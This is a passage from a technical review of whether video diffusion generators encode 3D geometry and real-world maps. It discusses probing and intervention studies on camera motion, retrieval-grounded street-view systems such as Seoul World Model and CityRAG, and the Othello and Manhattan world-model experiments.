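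Measurements of finished videos suggest that a model can encode 3D structure well internally and still generate geometrically inconsistent video. In the GeCo comparison of indoor clips, CogVideoX-5B had a lower geometric error than Wan 2.2, although Wan did better in the probe results. In PDI-Bench, Wan 2.2's clips had several times the error of real footage. This evidence is only tentative, because both tests have weaknesses and used a later version of Wan than the probes did.

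There is a clearer parallel in physics. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), linear probes on a small version of Wan distinguished physically possible clips from impossible ones with 81% accuracy. The same test on the compressed video, before it entered the denoiser, gave 50%, which is chance. Yet video generators still produce clips that break the same physical laws. Esmati and colleagues ran the generator's sampling procedure backwards from the clip to noise, instead of adding random noise to the clip as is usual. The activations therefore came from close to the path the generator would follow if it made that clip itself. The physical signal was stronger when the probed states followed this path more closely. Using this method to probe for 3D points would better show what happens during generation, though still only for filmed scenes.

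### A generator without readable depth

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry Forcing*, got worse results from DFoT, a smaller generator that makes a video frame by frame. They trained a depth decoder on its frozen activations, and the decoder did not recover meaningful geometry. The two studies used different generators and different decoders, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear, but Huang and colleagues also found large differences between generators.

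As a remedy, Wu, Wu and their co-workers retrained DFoT so that its activations resembled VGGT's. On 256-frame clips, the reprojection error fell from 0.358 to 0.334. But an existing method that copies features from an image model with no 3D training also reached 0.334, so this gain may not depend on geometry. When the camera turned through a full circle, however, the error between the first and last views fell from 297 to 272 with VGGT's features but rose to 315 with the image model's.

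### Changing the camera motion from inside

A network may not use information that can be decoded from it, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows in vision networks that count objects. Several teams have therefore intervened in video generators while they were running.

The best evidence is for camera motion. In *AC3D*, Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024) fed 1,000 real clips to a text-to-video model with 11.5 billion parameters and trained linear probes on its layers to predict the camera's path. The probes predicted the path best from layers 13 to 21 of 32. In the model's own generated videos, the broad camera movement was largely in place after the first tenth of the denoising.

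Two years later, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalAlign*, combined probes with interventions on Wan 2.2. Their linear probe reads the change in the activations between neighbouring frames and predicts how the camera turned and moved. They score it as

D = 1 − e / e_mean

where e is the probe's error and e_mean is the error from always guessing the average motion. A score of 0 means that the probe learned nothing useful. The score rose through the layers and denoising steps and then fell again.

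For the interventions, Wan generated videos from the first frames of real clips. At a chosen layer and step, Zhu and colleagues changed the part of the activations that varies over time in one of four ways:

- They removed it.
- They shuffled its order.
- They replaced it with that of another clip.
- They inserted that of a clip with a closely matching camera movement.

The researchers kept the prompt, starting noise and random seed the same. As a control, they made a change of equal size using activations from other clips. They then used software to estimate the camera's path in each finished video and compared it with the path in the real clip. The effect of the interventions rose and fell much as the probe score did.

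These changes could have disturbed the whole picture rather than the camera specifically, so Zhu and colleagues ran another test. They altered only the component related to camera motion and compared the effect with that of an equally large change to the scene content. The motion change shifted the camera's path far more. This is the most direct evidence so far that a general video generator uses an internal record of how the camera moves.

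Zhu and colleagues call the late decline "geometric state forgetting" and treat it as a fault, but it could be harmless. Their measurements show that the camera's path is fixed in the partly denoised video early on and stays fixed, so the network may have less need to represent the path separately by then. They retrained the affected layers with camera information from a 3D model, after which the probe score and the effect of the interventions stayed high to the end. The reprojection error fell from 8.4 to 6.5 pixels. But the retraining used clips from the same two collections as the test, and the original Wan 2.2 had no such training, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the material.

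In *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026), Hou and Rupprecht shifted patches of the partly denoised video without changing the activations. For each frame, they used a depth estimator and the reprojection formula to calculate where each patch should move under a chosen camera path. They moved the patches during the first fifth of the denoising, and the generator did the rest unaided. The resulting videos followed the requested camera rotations about as well as those of three dedicated camera-control systems, with a rotation error of 2.95 against 2.73 to 3.23. They followed changes of position less well, with an error of 0.039 against 0.018 to 0.032.

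A generator can continue a camera movement and fill in the surroundings once the movement is present in the early video. Hou and Rupprecht argue that prompts understate this ability because they often fail to trigger the intended motion. But the depths in the experiment came from outside the generator, so it does not show that the generator could have worked out by itself how far tower B should move relative to tower A.

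### Matching the same point in different frames

To keep a building the same from frame to frame, a generator has to link patches that show the same part of it. Researchers look for these links in the generator's attention. They take a patch in the first frame, find the patch in a later frame that attention matches to it most strongly, and check whether both show the same point.

*Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (Nam, Son and colleagues, 2025) measured how well layers of CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo matched patches between frames during generation, using a tracking program to supply the correct matches. Only a few layers did most of the matching, which improved during denoising and then got slightly worse at the end. Other layers matched each patch, with high confidence, to the same position on the screen, which is wrong whenever the camera moves.

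Matches from CogVideoX-5B, which was not trained for tracking, also followed points in real videos better than DINOv2 did, with an average accuracy of 46.9% against 42.1% on one test. A version of CogVideoX-2B that continues a given picture scored 16.4%, compared with 46.3% for the text-only version. Nam and colleagues attribute the lower score to that version's tendency to preserve the first frame and generate little motion.

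They then used the finding to improve the videos. At each step, the generator makes its normal noise estimate ε and a damaged estimate ε̂, for which a program sets the attention between frames to zero in the selected layers. The final estimate moves away from the damaged one:

ε̃ = ε + s (ε − ε̂)

where s sets the strength. Viewers preferred the quality of the new videos in 87% of comparisons for CogVideoX-2B and 61% for CogVideoX-5B. A score for the quality of individual frames rose as well, so the benefit was not limited to matching, and the experiment is only moderate evidence that the generator relies on these links for geometry.

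Ni, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GAD*, judge the matching between frames less favourably than Nam and colleagues do. In their examples from video generators, attention from one patch often spread over several regions of the other frame, including some that only looked similar, even after the scene had become recognizable. On a façade with forty identical windows, that would mix in information from the wrong windows. The two results may differ partly because Nam's team had people pick the most consistent generated clips for analysis.

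Ni and colleagues tested whether better links between frames would help by training the attention of three Wan models to agree with matches from a geometry model. They compared each model with a copy trained on the same extra footage without the matches. For the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, matching accuracy between frames of the 15-second output videos was at least 30% higher than for its copy. Because the footage was the same, the improvement must come from the supervision of attention. The links between frames therefore affect the geometry of the output, and ordinary training leaves them imperfect.

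In *CAMEO*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied CAT3D, which takes photographs and camera poses and generates the view from another pose, so it is not a general video generator. At one layer, attention reliably connected matching points in different views. These matches were as precise as those from VGGT when the viewpoint turned by up to 30 degrees, but much worse for larger turns. When the researchers forced each patch in that layer to attend only to itself, the scene collapsed into a distorted image. The same change in earlier layers had almost no effect.

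### Where an object goes

The position of a moving object is also set early. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed a basketball that falls and bounces in a video from the smallest Wan 2.1 model. In the first steps, attention from the video to the word "basketball" highlighted several possible positions in each frame, but only one remained by about step 5 of 50.

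Attention layers consist of several parallel units called heads. Li and colleagues switched off different groups of heads and regenerated a video of a falling ball. The ball no longer followed a coherent path when they switched off a small group that tracked its path and contributed strongly to the output. Switching off larger groups without this pattern changed the ball's size somewhat but not its motion, provided the earliest layers remained intact. The small group therefore helps determine where the ball goes in the picture. But the analysis centres on one prompt with a plain white background, and it does not test depth because the ball falls straight down in front of a still camera.

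### From separate ingredients to a scene

Matches and camera motion together are enough to compute distance. If the camera moves sideways by b metres and a point moves from x₁ to x₂ in the image, its distance is

Z = f b / (x₂ − x₁)

On the 50 m walk, tower A moves 500 pixels, which puts it 1,000 × 50 / 500 = 100 m away. Tower B moves 167 pixels, which puts it 300 m away. The interventions on Wan and CAT3D suggest that generators use both ingredients, but they were separate experiments on different models, and none shows that a network combines the two to compute the buildings' positions.

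A model that matches points accurately between views may not locate them accurately in 3D. Huang and colleagues compared models' 3D probe error with how accurately points could be matched between views by comparing activations. Among video generators, better matching went with lower 3D error. But DINOv2 matched points very well and was the worst at placing them in 3D.

An experiment on the scene itself would change one building's encoded position while a generator is making a video. Suppose researchers moved tower B in the activations from 300 m to 200 m away along the same line of sight, and shrank it by a third so that it still covered the same pixels in the first frame. If the generator uses 3D positions, the opening picture should hardly change, but B should drift faster during the walk:

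| Camera position | B at 300 m | B at 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 167 px | 167 px |
| 25 m west | 250 px | 292 px |
| 50 m west | 333 px | 417 px |

If the generator stores only positions in the picture, the edit would have no such effect. No one appears to have published an experiment like this on a video generator. The edit would have to be made in the early denoising steps, before the layout is fixed, but Huang and colleagues' probes work best when the clip is almost free of noise.

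## Supplying the real place from outside

Video generators recover much of the layout of a filmed scene when they receive the footage, but the tests on landmarks and street blocks gave little evidence that they store the layout of a real neighbourhood. Retrieval grounding compensates for this by giving the generator real images of the location during generation. The network then has to turn those images into the view from the requested camera pose.

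### Seoul World Model

*Grounding World Simulation Models in a Real-World Metropolis* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes Seoul World Model, which generates video along a path the user chooses on a map. It draws on 1.2 million panoramas of Seoul from the Korean service NAVER Map. A program cuts each panorama into eight ordinary views, and Depth Anything 3 estimates a depth map and camera pose for each view. GPS readings set the scale in metres, so every photograph has a position on the ground.

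The generator, a version of Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5 with further training, works in chunks of 77 frames. Before each chunk, a program finds the photographs nearest to the planned path, discards those that show too little of the upcoming view, and keeps up to five. For every frame, it then reprojects the nearest photograph into the target view, and the network receives the result along with the noisy latent frames.

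The two towers show why this works well with closely spaced photographs. Suppose a survey car took a picture every 10 m along the walk west. For the view from 50 m west, the nearest picture might come from 45 m west, where tower A is at pixel 450 and tower B at 317. Reprojection over the last 5 m moves A by 50 pixels and B by 17, which puts them correctly at 500 and 333. If the software placed B 15% too near, B would land 3 pixels off, compared with 30 pixels when the program had to reproject across the whole walk.

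Warping a photograph to a new viewpoint leaves holes where surfaces were hidden from the camera. If tower A hides tower B in a photograph from 25 m west, for example, warping it to the view from 50 m west leaves a gap where B should be. Seoul World Model therefore also gives the network the unwarped photographs, and the network can use attention to retrieve hidden surfaces and fine detail from them.

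The remaining problem is drift over long distances. Many video generators keep the first frame in memory as an anchor, but a few hundred metres down the road that frame no longer shows anything relevant. Seo and colleagues instead look up the photograph nearest to the end of the current chunk and give it a time label slightly later than the chunk's last frame, so the network generates towards it as a future frame. On a test with paths of about 500 m, the match with the real street was 12.94 dB with no anchor, 13.08 dB with the first frame as anchor, and 13.70 dB with the looked-up photograph.

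Street photographs also contain cars and pedestrians that will not be in the generated scene, so in training the team always paired a target sequence with photographs taken at a different time. Because the buildings matched but the traffic did not, the network learned to copy the buildings.

### Tests in Busan and Ann Arbor

Seo and colleagues tested the system in Busan, South Korea, and Ann Arbor, Michigan, neither of which appeared in its training data. They used 30 test sequences in each city, each with 365 frames and covering about 100 m. The system could look up photographs of the surrounding streets, but not those from the test sequence itself.

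The main score for fidelity to the place is masked PSNR, the PSNR used in the earlier return tests but computed without vehicles and pedestrians. The table compares two versions of the system with six video world models that received the starting frame and the camera path but no street images.

| System | Busan (dB) | Ann Arbor (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul World Model | 14.56 | 15.18 |
| Seoul World Model, fast version | 13.52 | 14.20 |
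| DeepVerse | 12.20 | 13.43 |
| Yume1.5 | 12.09 | 14.15 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 11.87 | 14.26 |
| Aether | 11.10 | 13.03 |
| LingBot-World | 10.48 | 12.51 |
| FantasyWorld | 10.01 | 11.97 |

All of these scores are low. A PSNR of 12.20 corresponds to a typical error of 63 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, and 14.56 to an error of 48. A blank frame in a photograph's average colour would score 11.9 if the photograph's pixel values had a standard deviation of 65, which is plausible for a street in daylight. The models without street images may draw convincing streets, but in Busan they matched the pixels of the real streets about as well as a blank frame would.

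The advantage over the best competitor was smaller in Ann Arbor (0.9 dB) than in Busan (2.4 dB). The fast version, which generates 15 frames per second on one chip and uses a single photograph at a time, had no advantage in Ann Arbor.

Seo and colleagues also repeated the Busan test with parts of the system removed one at a time. The last column is LPIPS, which uses a vision network to measure how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical.

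| Version | Masked PSNR (dB) | Masked LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 14.56 | 0.392 |
| No warped photograph | 12.33 | 0.525 |
| No unwarped photographs | 14.08 | 0.442 |
| No lookahead image or other anchor | 14.16 | 0.406 |
| Photographs and targets in training not from different times | 12.54 | 0.519 |
| No simulated towns in training | 13.52 | 0.427 |
| No Seoul street views in training | 13.99 | 0.411 |

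Warping matters most. Without it, the system scored barely above DeepVerse, even though it still received up to five photographs of the right street and DeepVerse received none. The photographs did help it draw something that looked like the street, since its LPIPS was still better than the best competitor's (0.588). But it placed buildings in the frame much less accurately than it did with warping, and its camera strayed further from the requested path.

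With one photograph per chunk instead of five, fidelity measured by masked PSNR fell slightly, by no more than about 0.3 dB. Realism measured by FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, was best with a single photograph. A generator with less information about a street can therefore produce video that is equally realistic but less like the real street.

### CityRAG

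CityRAG, the system that found Big Ben from Westminster Bridge, uses neither depth maps nor warping. Chou and colleagues collected 5.5 million Street View panoramas from ten cities and looked for stretches of road that Google's cars had covered at two different times, on paths averaging less than 5 m apart. This left 1.3 million panoramas for training. For each stretch, one pass became the video to generate and the other served as the reference.

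The generator is the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. It receives the reference video, a camera path in metres, and a first image that sets the weather and traffic. Added attention layers let every patch of the new video draw on every patch of the reference. Chou and colleagues varied the reference's length between 61 and 81 frames while the target always had 73, so that the network could not simply copy each frame from the reference frame with the same number.

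The network learned to search the reference recording. In one test, the reference car had stopped at an intersection to let others pass, so a building and fence appeared in the recording only after 10 seconds. The generated video, which followed its own camera path, correctly showed them at 7 seconds. When no single recording covers a turn in the user's route, the program joins recordings of the two streets, and the generated video stays smooth across the join.

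For the main test, Chou and colleagues chose ten camera paths from each city, all with turns of at least 45 degrees, so that the first image could not show everything. The layout score uses image patches that show fixed objects such as buildings, kerbs and poles. Software estimates the depth and pose of each generated frame, projects its patches into the real camera's view and compares their DINOv2 features with those of the patches they land on. This tests layout better than Tan's similarity score for street blocks because it depends on where objects are.

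| System | Input from the real street | Static-layout similarity | Masked PSNR (dB) | Camera rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityRAG | Reference video | 0.611 | 15.86 | 6° |
| Gen3C, video version | Reference video | 0.370 | 12.36 | 58° |
| TrajectoryCrafter | Reference video | 0.339 | 11.92 | 103° |
| Gen3C, image version | First image only | 0.299 | 12.86 | 83° |
| AnyV2V | Reference video | 0.240 | 11.83 | 129° |

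The camera errors explain much of this table. A generator whose camera points 58 degrees away from the requested direction shows a different part of the street, even if it could have drawn the right part well. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that none of the competing systems was built for this task. AnyV2V, for example, transfers the style of a picture to a video, and its camera never moved in the two examples they discuss.

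Two of the ten cities, London and São Paulo, were absent from CityRAG's training. PSNR there was 15.11, compared with 15.03 for the whole test set, and LPIPS was 0.517, compared with 0.504. The two cities supplied only 20 clips, so a small difference could easily go unnoticed. In the other eight cities, Chou and colleagues tested on streets from neighbourhoods they had also withheld from training. The network had seen much of the rest of Paris or San Francisco, but this gave it no measurable advantage on the withheld streets.

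In a smaller experiment limited to Honolulu, PSNR fell from 16.40 to 14.13 without the reference video, while FID improved slightly, from 14.50 to 14.04. The network had trained on other Honolulu streets, but without images of the test streets it behaved like an ordinary image-to-video model that follows a camera path. In another test, where the reference car was stuck in traffic while the requested path turned left, the network made effectively no use of the reference and generated a plausible street.

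### The geography is in the database

These results suggest that the street layout comes mostly from the stored images, and that the network contributes a general ability to turn images of a place into new views. Any knowledge of Seoul's streets that Seoul World Model gained in training would have been no use in Busan. When trained without any Seoul street views, it still scored 13.99 in Busan, closer to the full system's 14.56 than to DeepVerse's 12.20.

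GEN3C (the Gen3C of the CityRAG test), which generates video of static scenes from several pictures, provides similar evidence. When Seo and colleagues gave it the same Busan photographs as their own system, it reached 14.16 dB with no training on their street-view data. Its videos were less realistic than their system's, partly because the parked and passing cars in the photographs stayed frozen.

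Two later teams repeated the Ann Arbor test with other training data. Seoul World Model was not publicly available, so *Momentum* (Savov, Ailuro and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt its design from the same Nvidia model and trained it further only on video from simulated towns. *GeoSCope* (Kästingschäfer, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) replaced the photographs with a cloud of 3D points, which a mapping program builds from one recording of an earlier drive. The system renders the points from each frame's camera pose before the generator draws that frame. The team trained the system on nuPlan, driving footage that does not include the Ann Arbor recordings.

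| System | Information about Ann Arbor | Masked PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| HY-World 1.5 | Starting frame | 14.26 |
| Seoul World Model | Street images | 15.18 |
| Rebuilt version, trained on simulated towns | Street images | 16.30 |
| GeoSCope | 3D points from an earlier drive | 18.61 |
| GeoSCope's rendered points, without a generator | 3D points from an earlier drive | 8.10 |

A generator trained in invented towns reproduced real streets at least as well as one trained in Seoul. The exact ranking is less certain because both later teams took the Seoul model's score from its paper and ran the test themselves from the published description. The rebuilt version also followed the camera's changes of position less accurately than the original, with an error of 0.238 compared with 0.154.

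The last row shows how much the generator adds. The rendered points are sparse and have the wrong colours in places, so they match the real street worse than a blank frame probably would. The generator turns them into a video, reducing the typical pixel error from 100 to 30. It fills the holes, corrects the colours and adds traffic, but the points determine where the buildings go.

GeoSCope comes closest to an intervention on the supplied geography. Kästingschäfer and colleagues rendered the map's points from positions up to 3 m away from the true camera position and measured FVD, a version of FID for video. FVD was 188 with a correctly aligned map and 728 with the displaced map, which was worse than the original generator's 501 with no map at all. The displaced streets influenced the network's output. After training on maps with deliberate errors, its FVD on the displaced map fell to 299,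 so it can learn to use the map as a rough guide.

A more decisive experiment would give the generator photographs of one Busan street while telling it that the camera is on another. If the video showed the street in the photographs, the layout would have come entirely from outside the model. The starting models may also contain some knowledge of real cities, because they were trained on large collections of video before these teams retrained them. "Unseen" therefore means only that a place was left out of the retraining. This is a serious caveat for London, whose landmarks may well appear in the base model's training video, but it matters less for ordinary streets in Ann Arbor.

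Most of Seoul World Model's spatial model is outside the network, as in the systems that keep a 3D record. CityRAG's network has to work out the new views itself, without warped pictures, but its reference video usually follows nearly the same path as the new one and faces the same way, so the network mostly has to make small corrections. Neither system's scores cover the harder case of a camera that leaves the road and looks back at the street from a courtyard.

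### Limits of the evidence and the systems

The comparisons are better evidence of how much street images help than of what other generators have learned about real places. Seo and colleagues gave each competitor only the inputs it supports. DeepVerse accepts 27 kinds of camera movement rather than an exact path, and Yume1.5 receives the movement as text, so part of the gap in PSNR for both comes from the camera being in the wrong place. The CityRAG test has the same problem. Neither team tried a strong commercial generator with the name of the street in the prompt, which would have measured stored knowledge more directly.

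Grounding also depends on coverage. Street View cars photograph what is visible from the road on the day they pass, so a generator that takes its layout from their pictures will leave out a tower that went up afterwards. Where GeoSCope's map ends, the generator gradually reverts to what it learned in training. The video continues, and the invented streets can look as real as the mapped ones.

Other weaknesses come from the training data. Survey cars take pictures at equal distances, not equal times, so two neighbouring photographs can be minutes apart if the car stopped. As a result, vehicles sometimes appear or vanish abruptly in Seoul World Model's videos. CityRAG's data contains no snow, rain or night scenes, although users can supply a first image that shows them. CityRAG also no longer responds to new text prompts, because Chou and colleagues trained it with one fixed caption. It took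 90 seconds on eight Nvidia A100 chips to generate 73 frames, about seven seconds of video, which is too slow for a simulator that has to react to a driver.

### Project Genie and Street View

In May 2026, Google added a limited form of grounding to Project Genie, an experimental service that lets subscribers walk through worlds generated by Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026), in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*, announced on 19 May that users could pick a place in the United States on a map, choose a style such as "Stone Age" or a black-and-white film, and describe a character to control. Genie then generates a world to explore.

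According to the announcement, the world has its "starting location tied to Street View's real-world imagery". It does not mention retrieving more images as the user moves, which Seoul World Model and CityRAG do to stay on the real street. If Genie uses only images of the starting location, it has to invent whatever they don't show. Sessions last at most 60 seconds, according to 9to5Google, which is long enough to walk about 80 m and turn a corner. A user in a vehicle would leave the area around the starting point almost at once.

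The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model* reports that Diego Rivas, a product manager at DeepMind, described the feature as experimental, with worlds that look more like a video game than a photograph. The worlds do not yet follow the laws of physics, and in one demonstration a character ran through a row of cacti. Jack Parker-Holder, one of the researchers behind Genie 3, estimated that interactive worlds are six to 12 months behind video generation in accuracy.

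Jonathan Herbert of Google Maps considered spatial continuity the real breakthrough. A user can turn through 360 degrees, and Genie preserves what was behind them. This agrees with Genie 3's good results in tests of whether a place stays the same when the user returns to it. But this consistency doesn't establish geographic accuracy, and Google has apparently published no measurement of how closely these worlds match the real places where they start.

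Outside evidence is thin and informal. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* describes early demonstrations by Bilawal Sidhu, a former Google product manager, including racing a car down the Las Vegas Strip and walking through the White House. The article notes soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions. These faults are visible in the generated scenes themselves, and nobody checked the buildings along the route against a map.

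In February, before the Street View feature existed, Starling Lab (2026), a group at Stanford, tried Genie 3 with a historical photograph of the Dust Bowl as the starting image. The scene seemed spatially coherent for about 30 seconds, then the textures softened and the geometry became less definite. The tester found nothing in the output to distinguish the parts that came from the photograph from those Genie had made up. The Street View announcement mentions no such marking either, so a user who turns a corner in Project Genie may have to check a map to find out whether the buildings there exist.

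## What wrong layouts show about a learned world model

A generator that invents the buildings around the corner has depicted the street incorrectly, but this error alone does not show what the network has learned. At least three explanations fit the error, and they predict different results in further tests.

### Three explanations for a misplaced building

The patchwork hypothesis is that a generator recombines remembered photographs. It can reproduce how towers A and B look from the spots where people photograph them, but has no information about where they stand. The geometry-only hypothesis is that the network has general rules for how a scene changes as the camera moves, but no map of any particular place. The lost-map hypothesis is that the network has a partial map of the real place, but the finished picture often doesn't reflect it.

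To separate them, a researcher could name the usual spot for photographing the two towers, ask for the view from 50 m further west, and generate it ten times from different starting noise. In the correct view, tower A is at pixel 500 and tower B is at pixel 333.

| Hypothesis | The ten pictures | The activations | Where most errors should occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | Mostly the familiar photograph, whole or slid sideways, with B still to the right of A | The look of the towers, but no usable distances | Viewpoints far from any photographed one |
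| Geometry only | Possible scenes that differ between runs, with B at pixel 417 if the run puts it 200 m away and at 292 if it is 400 m away | Distances that fit each run's own picture | Anything the input does not show, in famous and obscure places alike |
| Lost map | B near pixel 333 in some runs and elsewhere in others | B's true position, more often than the pictures show it | Long or unusual camera paths |

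A generator might have a rough map of the area around the Eiffel Tower but only general geometry for a side street in Busan, so more than one hypothesis can be right. The systems that used street images in cities absent from their training had clearly learned some general geometry, but that does not rule out a partial map of other places.

### Why training on pictures might produce a world model

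When OpenAI presented Sora in 2024, it called scaling up video generators "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text to video generator*. OpenAI acknowledged that Sora got breaking glass wrong, that food did not always change when someone ate it, and that objects appeared out of nowhere, but it thought scaling could solve these problems. Generators have improved a great deal since then, but in the return tests of 2026 most of them still changed a street after the camera had left it.

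A convincing clip is weak evidence that a generator has learned a world model. In their survey of video generators as world models, Wang and colleagues note that a generated apple may fall because the prompt described it falling. Similarly, a prompt that puts an opera house behind a cathedral supplies the layout.

Whether a generator counts as a world model also depends on the definition. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) requires three properties: agreement between text, images and other kinds of input, spatial consistency, and events that follow physical and causal rules over time. Spatial consistency here includes correct geometry, correct overlap and objects that continue to exist when hidden, but the place does not have to be real. By this definition, a generator that moves buildings when the camera turns away fails one of the three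 requirements.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on a board game, gives a stricter definition of a world model as a mapping of a world that is ideally a homomorphism, meaning it preserves the world's structure. If corner Y is one block west of corner X in the city, moving one block west in the model must lead from its version of X to its version of Y.

The best-known evidence that a network can learn such a mapping without being taught it comes from the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small network, similar to a language model, on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or even the existence of a board. The network learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. There are far too many possible games to memorize,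 and which moves are legal depends on the whole arrangement of discs. The researchers could use probes to read that arrangement from the network's activations, and when they edited the encoded board, the predicted moves changed to match.

A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe for the state of the board does much better if it labels discs by whether they belong to the player about to move than if it labels them black or white. A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher looked for the right information in the wrong format. For example, if a generator stored the position of tower B relative to tower A, a probe for latitude and longitude might miss it.

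A network's limited number of weights is another reason to expect it to learn geometry, since training should favour short rules over long lists. Covering a square 200 m on each side with one picture per square metre in each of 36 directions would take 1.44 million pictures. A 3D model of the square plus the pinhole rule could produce all of them and would take fewer weights to store.

This argument supports general geometry much more strongly than maps. The pinhole rule applies to every photograph in the training set, so a network that learns it can use it billions of times. The layout of one street helps only with photographs of that street, and if there are only three, storing the layout may take more capacity than it saves. The argument therefore favours the geometry-only hypothesis for most places, and a map only for places that people have photographed from many positions. It also assumes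 that the network has limited capacity and that training finds the shortest solution, which experiments on simple motion call into question.

### Copying the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional clips of balls. In the simplest task, a ball moves sideways at constant speed, and the generator has to continue the clip from its first three frames. A program then measures the ball's speed in the generated frames.

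A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips, had an average speed error of 0.012 for speeds within the training range, close to the measurement's own error of 0.010. For sizes and speeds outside the range, its error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error on unfamiliar cases. For a smaller model, that error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

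Further experiments suggested that the generators imitated similar training examples instead of applying the rule. When Kang and colleagues trained one only on very slow and very fast balls, it pushed medium-speed balls towards one of those speeds. Another, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes reversed a slow ball's direction after the third frame, apparently because a fast ball moving the other way was the closest match in its training data.

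Kang and colleagues also tested which features decide the closest training match. They trained a generator on red balls and blue squares, then started clips with blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the object changed into the shape its colour had in training. Across the experiments, colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape. If a city generator matches its training photographs in the same way, it would get the colour of the stone right more reliably than the arrangement of the buildings. That pattern fits the results on landmarks and streets.

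These results support the patchwork hypothesis, but only for conditions outside the training range. When training left out a narrow range of speeds, the generators still drew motion at those speeds correctly. They also combined familiar events more reliably after training on more combinations of objects. Human judges found 67% of clips of new combinations physically wrong after training on 6 combinations, but 10% after training on 60. A generator trained on photographs from many points along a street might therefore draw the views in between correctly but fail to draw the view from a courtyard behind it.

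The experiment is weaker evidence about commercial generators, which learn from far more varied footage. Its clips are also flat, so it does not test perspective.

Esmati and colleagues provide a partial reply. They ran Kang's clips of thrown balls through three general video generators and trained linear probes on the activations. The probes recovered the ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three models. For its starting speed, R² was at least 0.99 in two models and 0.88 in the third, the smallest version of Wan. So the networks encode the quantities needed to apply the law of motion. But they had received the complete clip, in which the ball's speed is visible, whereas Kang's generators had to continue the motion. A network can encode a speed without applying the rule that it stays constant.

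A more recent study, *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026), questions how to interpret such gaps between activations and output. It looked for hidden physical knowledge in diffusion models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human skeleton. At every denoising step, these models compute an estimate of the finished motion from their activations. If a probe recovers more information from the activations than a simple test recovers from the estimate, the information may be harder to extract from the estimate.

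Ghorbani therefore trained equally flexible readouts on both. For balance, and for whether the body was off the ground, adding the activations to the estimate improved the score by at most 0.01. The activations held hidden knowledge only about how fast a jumping body falls, and this advantage did not last. In one model, adding them raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 a fifth of the way through denoising, but by 60% of the way the gain had shrunk to less than 0.02.

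The same study weakens a result on video. Esmati and colleagues had found that a linear probe could not distinguish possible from impossible clips in Wan's compressed video, and concluded that the denoiser constructs this information. Ghorbani first computed the size of the change between neighbouring frames, which requires no training. With that input, a linear probe picked the possible clip from a matched pair 78% of the time. When it judged each clip separately, it was right only 62% of the time. Esmati and colleagues reported 81% from inside the networks, though on a wider set of clips. The denoiser probably makes the information easier to read, but at least some of it is already in the input.

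### A taxi driver's Manhattan

Unlike physics experiments, which test general rules, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a network has learned the map of a real place. The researchers trained language-model-style networks on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route listed labels for the origin and destination, then compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The networks learned to predict the next direction and never received a map.

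The origins and destinations came from real taxi rides, but the researchers computed the routes. One data set had 2.9 million shortest paths. Another had 31 million shortest paths computed after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks through the city.

By the usual tests, all three networks had learned the city. The next turn they rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from their activations. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

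A network can name a legal next turn while knowing little about where it is on the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. Similarly, many Manhattan intersections allow the same turns, so a network can confuse two of them and still name a legal turn.

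They therefore tested longer continuations. For the compression score, they took two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so a network with a map should accept the same ones. The score is the share of cases in which it does. For distinction, they took routes that end in different places and looked for continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after that route and rejects after the other.

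They then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the program replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Routes in training | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
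| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

Without detours, at least 96% of the routes from every network were valid. Changing one turn in a hundred made about a third of the shortest-path network's routes invalid. The network trained on random walks did far better. It also had the most data, but the variety of the routes probably mattered more than their number, because the traffic version of the shortest-path network was trained on ten times as many routes as the plain version and did no better.

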